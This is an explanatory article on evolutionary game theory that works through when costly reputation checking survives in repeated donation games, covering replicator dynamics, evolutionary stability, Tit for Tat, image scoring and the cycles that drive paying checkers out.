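# Paying to Check Reputations: When Costly Monitoring Is Evolutionarily Stable in Repeated Cooperation Games

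## What is a costly checking strategy, and how does imitation decide its fate?

A costly checking strategy is a way of deciding whom to help in evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread or die out according to what they earn. A player who follows it gives something up to learn how the other person has treated people before, and helps only if that record is good.

In a large village, most people who ask for help are strangers. Some villagers ask around before helping, which takes an hour. Others help without asking, and a few accept help but never give it. When nearly everyone is helpful, asking around turns up only good reports, so the villagers who skip it end the year slightly better off. If villagers copy neighbours who seem to be doing well, the habit of asking should fade. But once nobody asks, the few who never help do best, and everyone else should soon copy them.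 Whether asking survives, and in how many villagers, depends on what each type of villager earns and on exactly how copying translates those earnings into the number of villagers of each type.

### The donation game and three ways to play it

The standard model strips the village down to one kind of encounter, the donation game. A donor may pay a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, with b larger than c. If the donor refuses, nobody gains or loses anything. With c = 1 and b = 3, two people who each help the other once come out 2 ahead, and two people who each refuse come out with nothing. Yet whatever the other one does, refusing saves the donor 1. (Played in both directions at once, this is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma.)

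In *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, Brandt and Sigmund (2005) consider only three strategies, which they believe capture an essential part of how reciprocity evolves. Unconditional cooperators always help, and defectors never do. Discriminators, or checkers, help or refuse depending on the recipient's past conduct. The population shares of cooperators, defectors and checkers are x, y and z, so x + y + z = 1. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same three strategies, labelled ALLC, ALLD and DISC, in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*.

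Only the checker needs to know anything about the partner, and only the checker pays the checking cost, k. In one version that Brandt and Sigmund discuss, k is a small charge for using a conditional rule. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) treats k as a contribution to a shared system that observes every encounter and keeps a single list of who is good. In both versions, the checker pays k even when the information doesn't change its decision.

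What a player can check depends on whether partners meet again. Under direct reciprocity, the same two players meet every round, and the checker is Tit for Tat, which helps in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Under indirect reciprocity, partners change every round, and when a player helps someone, a third party who has heard about it helps in return. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) turned this idea of Richard Alexander's into a model with reputations in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. They point out that the checker in this setting, a discriminator, can use other players' experience of a partner, while Tit for Tat relies on its own. This is a large advantage for anyone who meets many people a few times each.

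In both settings another round follows with probability w. The chance of at least n further rounds is then wⁿ, and the expected length of the game is 1 + w + w² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − w): two rounds when w is 0.5, ten when w is 0.9. If A(n) is what a player earns in the round n steps ahead, the expected total is

A(0) + wA(1) + w²A(2) + …

and multiplying by (1 − w) gives the average per round. A defector who meets an unconditional cooperator again and again collects b every time, so 10b on average when w is 0.9. Against Tit for Tat the same defector collects b once and nothing afterwards. With w = 0 there is no later round in which anyone could act on a record, and the two partners are worth the same.

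### Who counts as good?

With a fixed partner, the record is just whether the partner helped last time. With changing partners, people need a rule for turning what they saw or heard into a reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) separates this assessment rule from the action rule, which determines what a player does given the reputations. Like many models in this literature, its model makes reputations binary (good or bad) and public, so everyone agrees on each player's reputation. The checker's action rule is always to help good players and refuse bad ones. The assessment rule can vary, and the table gives the donor's new reputation under three such rules.

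| Donor's act | Recipient's reputation | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Helps | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |

Image scoring ignores the recipient altogether when judging a donor. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, a donor's score rose by one point for every act of help and fell by one for every refusal. The version in the table, which they used for their algebra, keeps only the last act. The purpose of checking is to refuse bad recipients, but under image scoring, a checker who does so looks bad to the next person who checks. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, calls the strategy paradoxical for this reason.

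Simple standing removes the paradox by excusing donors who refuse to help a bad recipient. The idea goes back to Robert Sugden's 1986 notion of good standing. Stern judging also makes donors bad if they help a bad recipient. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub simulated 64 tribes of 64 people in *Stern-Judging* (2006), the paper that gave the rule its name. Each tribe had its own assessment rule, and tribes that lost conflicts shifted towards the winners' rule. Stern judging emerged, though everyone in that model learned reputations without paying to check them.

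Simple standing and stern judging differ in only one row of the table. Sigmund notes the oddity that, under both rules, a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient becomes good. These three rules are a small sample. If the donor's own reputation may also count, Sigmund calculates that there are 256 possible assessment rules and 16 action rules, which combine into 4,096 strategies, though he considers most of them nonsensical.

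### From copying to an equation

Px, Py and Pz are the average payoffs of cooperators, defectors and checkers, and they depend on the current mixture of strategies. In the model, this mixture changes through imitation. From time to time, a player compares payoffs with another player chosen at random. If the other earned more, the player switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise the player keeps its own.

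Now count the checkers. Comparisons between a checker and a defector occur in proportion to yz. If checkers earn more, some of those defectors convert, and the share of checkers rises at the rate yz(Pz − Py). If defectors earn more, checkers convert instead and their share falls at the rate yz(Py − Pz). But a fall of yz(Py − Pz) is the same thing as a rise of yz(Pz − Py), so a single expression covers both cases. Cooperators contribute a matching term. Choosing the unit of time so that the constant of proportionality disappears gives

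dz/dt = yz(Pz − Py) + xz(Pz − Px).

Take z outside, and use the fact that x + y = 1 − z. What remains is

dz/dt = z(Pz − P̄), with P̄ = xPx + yPy + zPz.

P̄ is the average payoff in the whole population. The same steps give dx/dt = x(Px − P̄) and dy/dt = y(Py − P̄). Together these are the replicator equation, in which the per-head growth rate of a strategy's share equals its payoff minus the average payoff. The equation also describes a population in which payoff means offspring and children inherit their parents' strategy, so biologists and economists can use the same algebra for different processes.

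Suppose, for illustration, that half the village are cooperators earning 1, three tenths are defectors earning 3, and one fifth are checkers earning 2. The checkers gain 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.10 from the cooperators and lose 0.3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.06 to the defectors, for a net gain of 0.04. The shorter calculation gives the same result, since the average payoff is 1.8 and 0.2 × (2 − 1.8) = 0.04. The checkers' share grows here even though defectors earn more.

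Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, gave a reason for making the chance of switching proportional to the difference in payoffs. He considered people who remember only the last round, see one other person's choice and its payoff, and want a rule that never lowers their expected payoff, whatever payoffs the options give. Of all the rules with that property, the best is to copy only people who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did. Copying anyone who did better lacks the property. Suppose one option always gives 10, and another gives 11 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing, so it averages 9.9. People who copy anyone who did better will leave the better option in nine comparisons out of ten and return to it in only one. With proportional copying, the rate of switching to the worse option is proportional to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the rate of switching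 back is proportional to 0.1 × 10 = 1. The difference, 0.1, equals the gap between the averages.

Because of that cancellation, the derivation also doesn't require players to know their average earnings. An earlier proof by Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert assumed that players compare their average earnings over games with the whole population, and sometimes copy someone who is doing worse. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) derives the same equation from players who compare the results of one game each and copy only those who earned more. This derivation requires a very large population, in which the luck of individual meetings averages out. Small populations, where copying is partly random, require other methods.

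The replicator equation also requires the chance of copying to be strictly proportional to the payoff difference. Fontanari shows that it no longer follows under the popular Fermi rule, which makes that chance an S-shaped function of the difference. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys imitation rules under which strategies with higher payoffs always have higher per-capita growth rates, and much of the replicator equation's behavior carries over to all of them. A strategy that earns less than some single rival in every possible mixture still dies out, but curved rules can let a strategy survive if a blend of rivals always beats it and no single rival does. The copying rule therefore affects the speed and path of change more than the fate of a plainly inferior strategy.

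### Only the gap between payoffs matters

The average payoff P̄ appears in all three equations, and for most purposes it can go. The per-head growth rate of the ratio z/x is the growth rate of z minus the growth rate of x:

(Pz − P̄) − (Px − P̄) = Pz − Px.

The ratio of two strategies therefore grows at a rate equal to the gap between their payoffs, whatever a third strategy earns. Anything that raises or lowers everyone's payoff by the same amount has no effect on the shares. Hofbauer and Sigmund express this using the payoff table, where each column lists what every strategy earns against one type of player. Adding a constant to a whole column does not change the dynamics.

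In a village without checkers, imitation drives out cooperation. Cooperators help everyone, so each villager receives an average of bx per round, where x is the share of cooperators. Defectors earn bx and cooperators earn bx − c. The gap is c regardless of b, so the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows as e^(ct) whether help is worth 300 or 3. With c = 1 and a village that starts out 99% cooperative, defectors reach half the population after about 4.6 units of time (the natural logarithm of 99) and 99% after about 9.2. Average earnings fall from 0.99(b − c) to 0.01(b − c), even though each villager who switched did so to earn more.

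For checkers two gaps matter, Pz − Px and Pz − Py. The cost k lowers both by the same amount.

### What it takes to stay put

Suppose now that almost everyone already plays one strategy. Can a few people with another one get a foothold? John Maynard Smith, the biologist who brought game theory to the study of animal contests, gave the usual test. Write E(A, B) for what an A-player earns against a B-player, and let a small share ε of mutants M turn up among residents R. When people meet at random, they earn on average

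residents: (1 − ε)E(R, R) + εE(R, M)
mutants: (1 − ε)E(M, R) + εE(M, M).

While ε is tiny, nearly everyone's partner is a resident, and the terms with 1 − ε settle the matter unless they tie. R is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if two conditions hold for every possible mutant:

- Equilibrium condition: E(M, R) is no larger than E(R, R).
- Stability condition: if E(M, R) equals E(R, R), then E(M, M) is smaller than E(R, M).

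Defection is stable in the plain donation game because, against a defector, another defector earns 0 and a cooperator earns −c. A strategy is strictly stable if, like defection here, it earns more against itself than any mutant earns against it. Glynatsi and colleagues use this strict version as their working definition of an ESS. Cooperation is not stable, since a defector among cooperators earns b while the cooperators earn b − c.

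Even strict stability protects a strategy only against small groups of newcomers. In a population choosing between an old and a new telephone standard, two old phones might give each user 1 and two new phones 4, while mismatched phones do not connect. The old standard is strictly stable because a lone owner of a new phone earns nothing. But if a share ε of users have new phones, old users earn 1 − ε on average and new users earn 4ε, so the new standard spreads once ε exceeds 1/5. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this threshold the invasion barrier.

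Neutral stability is weaker than evolutionary stability. It arises when the mutant ties with the residents on every count, as when a defector who apologises while refusing does exactly as well as one who refuses without apologising. Neither drives the other out. Under the replicator equation their shares stay constant, while in a real, finite population the shares drift by chance. This drift doesn't change anyone's earnings while it goes on, but it may carry the population to a mixture in which a third strategy that had been losing begins to earn more than the rest.

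In other populations, no single strategy is stable but a mixture is. The standard example is a contest over food worth 2 between animals that fight (hawks) and animals that yield (doves). Two hawks risk injury and average −1 each, two doves average 1 each, and a hawk takes the full 2 from a dove, which gets 0. If a share h are hawks, they earn 1 − 2h more than doves. Hawks therefore spread when they are fewer than half and decline when they are more, so the population settles at one half from any starting mixture. Everyone earns the same there, as under neutral stability, but if the share of hawks moves away from one half, the resulting payoff difference brings it back. An animal that fights in half of its contests is itself an ESS. When it is common, hawks and doves earn as much as it does, but it does better against hawks than hawks do and better against doves than doves do.

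The ESS test compares residents with one kind of mutant at a time, and reputation models often restrict the mutants further. In Glynatsi and colleagues' version, a mutant may act differently but has to accept the common assessment rule. Sigmund stresses that a population can therefore be safe against every other way of acting on reputations but not against people who judge by another rule. When three strategies are present at once, pairwise comparisons may also fail to determine the outcome. If A loses to B, B to C, and C to A, their shares may spiral in to a steady mixture, circle around it forever, or swing outwards until each strategy in turn makes up almost the whole population. Which of these happens depends on the sizes of the payoff gaps as well as their signs.

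## Is checking stable when it costs nothing?

When k = 0, anyone can look up a partner's record for free. This case separates the problems of checking itself from those of paying for it. If there are enough checkers, they can keep defectors out, but they cannot keep out the unconditional cooperators whom defectors exploit.

### How many checkers does it take to beat defectors?

Take two partners who meet in every round, so that the checker is Tit for Tat. Brandt and Sigmund work out what each type earns per round, on average, against each other type:

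| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | −c | b − c |
| Defector | b | 0 | b(1 − w) |
| Checker | b − c | −c(1 − w) | b − c |

The factor 1 − w is the weight of the opening round, the only one in which a defector can cheat Tit for Tat.

Suppose the village contains only checkers and defectors. When the partner is a checker, a checker earns wb − c more than a defector would. When the partner is a defector, a checker earns c(1 − w) less. Weighting these by how often each kind of partner turns up gives the checkers' overall advantage:

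z(wb − c) − (1 − z)c(1 − w) = w(b − c)z − c(1 − w).

This is positive when

z > (1 − w)c / (w(b − c)).

With b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds on average (w = 0.9), checkers need to make up only 1/18 of the population, or about 5.6%, to do as well as defectors. With two rounds on average, they need to make up half. At w = c/b = 1/3, they need to make up the whole population, and in shorter games defectors win from any starting point.

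Checkers and defectors can coexist exactly at the threshold, but the balance is unstable. Imitation leads the village to all checkers if there is even one checker above the threshold number, and to all defectors if there is one too few. The set of starting mixtures that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction. Longer games shrink the defectors' basin but never eliminate it.

### The same question with changing partners

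Nowak and Sigmund analysed the version in which partners change and checkers use image scoring based only on the recipient's last act. In each round, a player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient. Information doesn't reach everyone, so a checker knows a given recipient's score only with probability q. A checker who doesn't know the score assumes it is good and helps.

The threshold comes out of a short calculation of what a good score is worth. Call that value G, and consider someone who has just helped. With probability w there is another round. Half the time this person will be the recipient, will collect an extra b if the donor is a checker who knows the score (probability qz), and will still have the good score afterwards. The other half of the time the person is a donor again, and the new act replaces the old one. So

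G = (w/2)(bqz + G), which gives G = wbqz / (2 − w).

Helping pays for itself when G is larger than c, that is, when

z > c(2 − w) / (bwq).

This is the minimum share of checkers in Nowak and Sigmund's model. If it exceeds 1, no number of checkers is enough. Even if the game goes on practically for ever (w close to 1), the threshold only falls to c/(bq), so checkers can hold out against defectors only if

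q > c/b.

Cooperation can evolve only if the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation exceeds the ratio of the cost of helping to its benefit (c/b). Nowak and Sigmund point out that this resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which help for relatives can evolve if relatedness exceeds c/b.

q must be large enough, and the game must also last enough rounds for a reputation to be useful. Setting the threshold equal to 1 and solving for the expected length of the game gives a minimum of (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds. With b = 1, c = 0.1 and full information (q = 1), this is 1.1/0.9, or about 1.2 rounds. With q = 0.2 it is 3 rounds, and with q = 0.11, barely above c/b, it is 21.

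The figure of 1.2 rounds applies only to a population made up entirely of checkers, which can then just repel the first few defectors. Checkers in the minority need longer games. With the same b, c and q and an average of ten rounds, they must still make up about 12% of the population. The calculation also leaves out unconditional cooperators.

### Why Tit for Tat is not evolutionarily stable

In 1981 Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton claimed that Tit for Tat is an evolutionarily stable strategy, and Maynard Smith repeated the claim in his 1982 book on evolutionary games. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein objected in 1984 that Tit for Tat does not satisfy Maynard Smith's own definition. Brandt and Sigmund, who recount the dispute, agree with Selten and Hammerstein.

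Tit for Tat is not evolutionarily stable even when checking is free. When unconditional cooperators enter as mutants in a population of Tit for Tat players, every record is good, so both strategies always cooperate and earn b − c in every pairing, as the payoff table shows. The equilibrium condition therefore holds only as a tie, and the stability condition fails because residents earn no more against mutants than mutants earn against each other. Maynard Smith showed in an appendix to his book that unconditional cooperation is an equally good reply to Tit for Tat.

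Image scoring has the same weakness. Berger and Grüne (2016), in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, note that checkers are only neutrally stable in all four versions of the two-score model that Nowak and Sigmund analysed.

Nowak and Sigmund made checkers less trusting in a game with a fixed number of rounds by having them help in the first round only with some probability p. Checkers and cooperators then no longer earn the same, and without defectors they settle into a stable mixture. With defectors present, the shares of the three strategies cycle around a mixed state if there are enough checkers; otherwise, defectors take over. Random shocks can widen the cycles until the population reaches a state from which defectors take over.

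In any case, more trusting checkers replace suspicious ones. The more trusting type gives up more in the opening round, but more of its members then have good scores in the next round, when other checkers reward them. This reward exceeds the extra loss whenever checkers of both types together make up more than c/b of the population. Checkers therefore become more trusting until p reaches 1, where they again tie with unconditional cooperators.

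### Drift and the defectors' Pyrrhic victories

In a village of checkers and unconditional cooperators with no defectors, everyone earns b − c whatever the mix. The mixtures therefore form a line of equilibria, from all checkers to all cooperators, and only chance changes the proportions.

The position matters only when a defector arrives. With a fixed partner, a lone defector earns b from each cooperator and b(1 − w) from each checker, an average of b − wbz. The residents earn b − c. The defector therefore does worse than they do only if

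z > c/(wb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, this requires more than 37% of the village to be checkers. The threshold is higher than the 5.6% needed against defectors alone because defectors can now exploit unconditional cooperators.

Between 5.6% and 37%, defectors spread at first because they earn more than everyone else. They harm cooperators more than checkers, since a checker loses c to a defector once, while a cooperator loses it in every round. Checkers therefore out-earn cooperators by wcy. As defectors multiply, the cooperators they exploit disappear fastest, and defectors increasingly meet checkers, who refuse them. Eventually defectors earn less than the average villager and die out. Nowak and Sigmund called this a Pyrrhic victory.

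Brandt and Sigmund's equations show how the checkers fare during such an episode. Their share grows at the per-head rate

y[w(b − c)z − c(1 − w)],

and the term in square brackets is the advantage over defectors worked out earlier. Above 5.6%, then, the checkers' share rises for as long as any defectors remain. Below it, the share falls and the defectors win for good.

They also found that x^((1−w)/w) · z^(−1/w) multiplied by the bracketed term stays constant along every path, which makes the course of an invasion easy to calculate. The table shows this course for b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, starting from a village of checkers and cooperators with a trace of defectors.

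| Checkers at the start | Defectors at their peak | Checkers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 79% | 99% |
| 20% | 30% | 69% |
| 30% | 4% | 46% |
| 40% | No rise | 40% |

The village ends up better protected when defectors come closer to taking it over. If 10% of the village are checkers at the start, defectors grow to almost four fifths of it, but nearly everyone left at the end is a checker.

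This leads to a surprising result in the two papers, that cooperation is safer when defectors try to invade often. For defectors to win, the share of checkers must first drift by chance from above 37% to below 5.6%, which takes time. If a few defectors arrive while the share is in between, their failed invasion pushes it back above 37% and the drift starts over. If attempts are rare, the share may fall below 5.6% before any defectors interrupt the drift, and the next invasion succeeds.

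The argument depends on defectors arriving in small, occasional batches. Brandt and Sigmund assume that new types appear too rarely for their arrival to change the shares. If players instead switch strategy at random at a steady rate, the switching itself changes the shares. Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, found that in a game with errors, such switching favours cooperators over defectors as long as c is small relative to b.

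The result also depends on how the game ends. In Nowak and Sigmund's model of indirect reciprocity with exactly two rounds, where every player gives and receives once in each, the Pyrrhic zone runs from a share of checkers of c/(b − c) to 2c/b, or 50% to 67% when b = 3 and c = 1. When they replaced the fixed length with a constant chance w of another round, the zone vanished, leaving a single threshold below which defectors win and above which they die out. That threshold is c/(wb) when everybody's score is known.

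The reason is the paradox of image scoring, in which a checker who refuses to help a defector looks bad afterwards. When everybody knows that the second round is the last, refusing in that round does a checker no harm, and checkers earn cy more than cooperators, much as Tit for Tat players do. When another round is always possible, the checkers' payoff lies between those of the defectors and the cooperators. So whenever defectors are increasing relative to cooperators, they are also increasing relative to checkers, and nothing restores the checkers' share. In Brandt and Sigmund's version of this case, with full information and no errors, the checkers' share stays constant while the defectors' share rises or falls.

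Frequent invasions do not protect such a village. An attempt made while the village is above the threshold leaves it unchanged, and each further attempt may come when it is below. Frequent invasions do benefit Tit for Tat, but for image scoring the benefit depends on everyone playing the same known number of rounds, which Brandt and Sigmund think unlikely outside the laboratory.

### Cycles in computer simulations

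Nowak and Sigmund's simulations include the chance events that the equations leave out. Each of 100 players had a score, which started at 0 and could range from −5 to +5, and a cut-off, and helped anyone whose score was at least that cut-off. Players with a cut-off of −5 always helped, and those with a cut-off of +6 never did. The strictest players who would still help a newcomer had a cut-off of 0. Helping cost 0.1 and gave the recipient 1, and at the end of each generation players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs.

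In one run they drew 125 random pairs per generation, so that each player took part in 2.5 encounters on average, as donor or recipient. No new strategies could appear. After 20 generations the cut-offs −4, −1 and 0 dominated, and by generation 166 every player had a cut-off of 0. Checking took over only because chance and selection had removed every other strategy, including those that seemed harmless.

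Nowak and Sigmund then let one offspring in a thousand take up a random strategy, raised the number of pairs to 300 per generation, and ran the simulation for ten million generations. No strategy won permanently. Populations with cut-offs of 0 or −1 cooperated for long stretches, until players with cut-offs of −4 or −5 spread through them by chance. Defectors then took over, and strict checkers later displaced them. When Nowak and Sigmund removed unconditional cooperators from the set of possible strategies, cooperative populations lasted much longer. This is good evidence that unconditional cooperators had let defectors take over, since defectors could still appear as freely as before.

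In another set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act, whatever the population size, and each player took part in 20 encounters per generation. Averaged over ten million generations, cooperative strategies (cut-offs of 0 or less) made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Ten onlookers are about half of the smallest population and a tenth of the largest, and c/b was also a tenth in these runs. The results match the condition q > c/b only roughly, because players here accumulate scores over many acts, but cooperation does decline as the population grows towards the size at which it should fail under the simpler model.

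Others have found the same pattern. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, found that image scoring led to cycles of cooperation and defection when players were paired at random. Cooperation became almost complete when players could choose whom to help within their group. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examined simulations of direct reciprocity that were not limited to three strategies. Collapses typically began with a neutral mutant that made room for a third strategy. Such indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the transitions between equilibria in populations of more than 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

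That last figure is a reason not to rely on a larger population to solve the problem. Drift is slower in a large population, but a strategy that strictly loses to the residents is also less likely to spread by luck, so neutral drift is nearly the only way left for another strategy to spread.

The neutral line is also fragile in another way. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) considers games so long that the first round no longer matters. When checking is free, almost every starting mixture loses its defectors and settles on the line. But the line exists only because two payoffs are exactly equal, so an arbitrarily small change to the equations can destroy it. With even a tiny cost for using Tit for Tat, the population moves along the former line from checkers to unconditional cooperators.

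## What share of defectors makes a paid check worthwhile?

A check can recover its cost only by saving help that would otherwise go to a defector, so each check is worth less as checkers make defectors rarer.

### Two break-even points

The simplest case is again a fixed partner, with Tit for Tat as the checker. Brandt and Sigmund use the costly version of Tit for Tat from *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) and subtract k from its payoff in each round. A one-off payment can be spread over the rounds, so paying 0.5 at the start of a relationship that lasts ten rounds on average is equivalent to k = 0.05.

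Averaging the payoffs over the partners a player may meet gives

Px = b(x + z) − c
Py = b(x + z) − wbz
Pz = b(x + z) − c + wcy − k.

All three payoffs include the term b(x + z), because cooperators and checkers help any new partner at least once. A defector loses wbz because checkers stop helping it after the first round. A checker saves wcy by not helping defectors after that round, but loses k by checking.

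Two subtractions give the break-even points:

Checkers earn more than cooperators when the share of defectors, y, is greater than k/(cw), because Pz − Px = wcy − k. Cooperators earn more than defectors when the share of checkers, z, is greater than c/(bw), because Px − Py = wbz − c.

The benefit b does not appear in the first condition because a checker and a cooperator receive the same help and differ only in what they give away. In long games the condition is close to y > k/c, so if a check costs a twentieth as much as helping, about one partner in twenty must be a defector. Shorter games require a larger share of defectors because a checker learns nothing in time for the first round.

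The second condition does not include k because neither cooperators nor defectors pay it. The share of checkers that protects cooperators is therefore the same as when checking is free.

If there are no cooperators, y = 1 − z and the comparison between checkers and defectors becomes

Pz − Py = w(b − c)z − c(1 − w) − k,

which is positive when

z > (c(1 − w) + k) / (w(b − c)).

The cost therefore raises the number of checkers needed to overcome defectors. The table shows the thresholds for b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9.

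| | k = 0 | k = 0.05 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors needed for checkers to out-earn cooperators | 0% | 5.6% | 22.2% |
| Checkers needed for cooperators to out-earn defectors | 37.0% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Checkers needed to out-earn defectors when there are no cooperators | 5.6% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

(It is a coincidence of these numbers that 5.6% appears twice.)

The cost of checking matters most in very long games. When w = 1 and checking is free, the last threshold is zero, so even a few checkers can spread among defectors. If checking costs k, the threshold rises to k/(b − c), or 2.5% when k = 0.05. So a population of defectors can resist a small enough group of checkers, however long the game lasts.

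Cooperators can invade a village of checkers once checking costs k. When checking was free, a cooperator who arrived there tied with the residents and could spread only by chance. Now the cooperator earns b − c and the residents earn b − c − k, so checking fails the equilibrium condition for an ESS. Of the three strategies, only defection is evolutionarily stable.

### Why the village does not settle at the break-even point

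All three strategies earn the same in only one mixture, where the share of defectors is y = k/(cw), the share of checkers is z = c/(bw), and the rest are cooperators. With k = 0.05, that means 5.6% defectors, 37.0% checkers and 57.4% cooperators. Each strategy then earns 1.83 per round, compared with 2 in a village where everyone helps and nobody checks.

The mixture exists only if the two shares add up to less than 1, which requires k < c(w − c/b). Here the limit is about 0.57, more than half the cost of helping. Above it, the village cannot have both enough defectors to make checking worthwhile and enough checkers to protect cooperators.

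The village swings around this point, and each swing is larger than the last. When defectors become more common, checking becomes more worthwhile, so checkers multiply and defectors decline, but this correction comes late and overshoots.

This depends on two opposing feedbacks. When cooperators gain on defectors, there are fewer defectors, so checkers also become a larger share of the village. More checkers leave defectors worse off, so cooperators gain faster still. When checkers gain on cooperators, defectors also become a smaller share of the village, which reduces the reason to check and slows the checkers' growth. The first effect is proportional to b and the second to c, so the first is stronger because b is larger than c.

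To make this exact, treat each possible village as a point on a map, with ln(x/y) measured from left to right and ln(z/x) from bottom to top. These ratios grow at rates equal to payoff gaps, so the point moves to the right at speed wbz − c and upwards at speed wcy − k. A small step to the right raises z by yz times the length of the step, and a small step upwards lowers y by the same proportion. If we follow a small patch of neighbouring villages, its area therefore grows at the rate

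wb·yz − wc·yz = w(b − c)yz.

This is positive wherever all three strategies are present. If a path returned to its starting point, the area of the region it enclosed could never change, but that is impossible if every patch inside the region is growing. So the village can't repeat a cycle exactly or spiral in to the mixed point.

Close to the mixed point, solutions to the same equations spiral outward. When k = 0.05, each circuit takes about 37 units of time and roughly doubles the distance from the point.

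Brandt and Sigmund reach the same conclusion from the eigenvalues at the mixed point, which have positive real parts, and from E. C. Zeeman's 1980 work on the dynamics of three-strategy games. They find one exceptional path, which leads from the mixed point to the balance between checkers and defectors at z = 8.3%, where no cooperators are left. That balance is a saddle. A nearby village first moves towards it, because cooperators do badly there, and then away towards more checkers or more defectors. Every other path that starts with some of each strategy ends with defectors only, unless it starts exactly at the mixed point.

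Toupo and colleagues found the same outcome in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gave no weight to the opening round and was not a donation game (its payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0). The size of the cost changed the paths their populations took, but defectors eventually took over at every size.

### How fast do checkers disappear?

Without defectors, y = 0 and the gap between checkers and cooperators is simply −k. The ratio z/x then shrinks exponentially:

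z/x = (z₀/x₀)e^(−kt),

where z₀ and x₀ are the shares at the start. The ratio halves every ln 2/k units of time, or about every 14 units when k = 0.05.

If 99% of a village are checkers and the other 1% are cooperators, checkers take more than 100 units of time to fall to 37%, the level below which defectors can invade. By comparison, defectors need only about 4.6 units to go from 1% to half of a village without checkers. Cutting the cost of checking to 0.005 lengthens the checkers' decline to more than 1,000 units. The decline takes proportionally longer as the cost falls, but at any cost above zero the checkers' share still falls below 37%.

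A defector who appears early, while more than 37% of the village are checkers, dies out without helping the checkers much. Checkers increase relative to cooperators only while defectors make up at least 5.6% of the village, and a single defector is far below that share.

### One cycle and then collapse

Suppose a village starts with 60% checkers, 0.1% defectors and the rest cooperators, with b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9 and k = 0.05 as before. Defectors are too rare to make checking worthwhile, so villagers copy the cooperators, who save the hour that checking takes. There are still enough checkers to make defection unprofitable, so the defectors also decline, to about five in a million.

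After about 19 units of time, checkers fall below 37% of villagers. Defectors now earn more than cooperators and start to recover, but nobody has a reason to resume checking because there are still almost no defectors to catch. When defectors get back to 0.1%, after about 38 units, only 19% of villagers are checkers.

Defectors pass 5.6% about seven time units later, and from then on checkers earn more than cooperators. Defectors exploit the cooperators and grow to more than three quarters of the village, while checkers drop to about 13%, which is just enough for them to recover. As cooperators become rare, defectors meet mostly other defectors and checkers, who give them nothing after the first round, and the checkers overtake them. By about 63 time units after the start, checkers make up about 98% of the village and cooperators about 1%.

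The apparent recovery leads to a worse collapse. With so many checkers, defectors shrink to a far smaller number than before and take much longer to come back. Meanwhile, checking still costs 0.05 a round and catches almost nobody. By the time defectors are common again, more than 200 time units later, fewer than one villager in a thousand is a checker, and this time defectors take over permanently.

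When checking is free, the extra checkers left after a failed invasion stay until chance removes them, but when checking has a cost, imitation removes them at a steady rate.

The replicator equation unrealistically treats the population as infinite, so a strategy can shrink to a billionth of the village and still recover. In a real village, the last defector would leave or change habits, and the next invasion would have to wait for a newcomer, giving cooperators even longer to replace checkers. Imhof and colleagues found the same cycle in finite populations, from defectors to Tit for Tat to unconditional cooperators and back, but in their model the population may spend almost all its time at Tit for Tat.

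### Does a public reputation change the thresholds?

When partners change every round, the checker pays to use a public list of who is good. Sasaki and colleagues study such a list with four strategies, one of which uses the list without paying. They do not work out the simpler case of cooperators, defectors and paying checkers in a very long game without mistakes, so the thresholds below are a new calculation based on their payoff rules.

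**Simple standing.** Cooperators and checkers are always good under this rule. A defector is bad after refusing a good recipient but good after refusing a bad one. If g is the share of the population in good standing, then

g = (1 − y) + y(1 − g), which gives g = 1/(1 + y).

Checkers help only the good, so they pay c/(1 + y) per round where cooperators pay c. They receive the same help as cooperators do. Their advantage is

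Pz − Px = cy/(1 + y) − k,

which is positive when

y > k/(c − k).

With c = 1 and k = 0.05, checking is worthwhile once defectors exceed 5.3% of the village, almost the same threshold as with Tit for Tat. Cooperators get a higher payoff than defectors when z > c(1 + y)/b. The mixed point has 5.3% defectors, 35.1% checkers and 59.6% cooperators. These shares give all three strategies the same payoff, 1.842, which confirms the calculation.

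This mixed point is also unstable. On the same map as before, areas grow at the rate (2b − c)yz/(1 + y)², which is again positive in every mixture. The swings grow faster than they do with Tit for Tat. One circuit near the point takes about 39 time units and multiplies the distance from it by five, whereas a circuit with Tit for Tat roughly doubles that distance.

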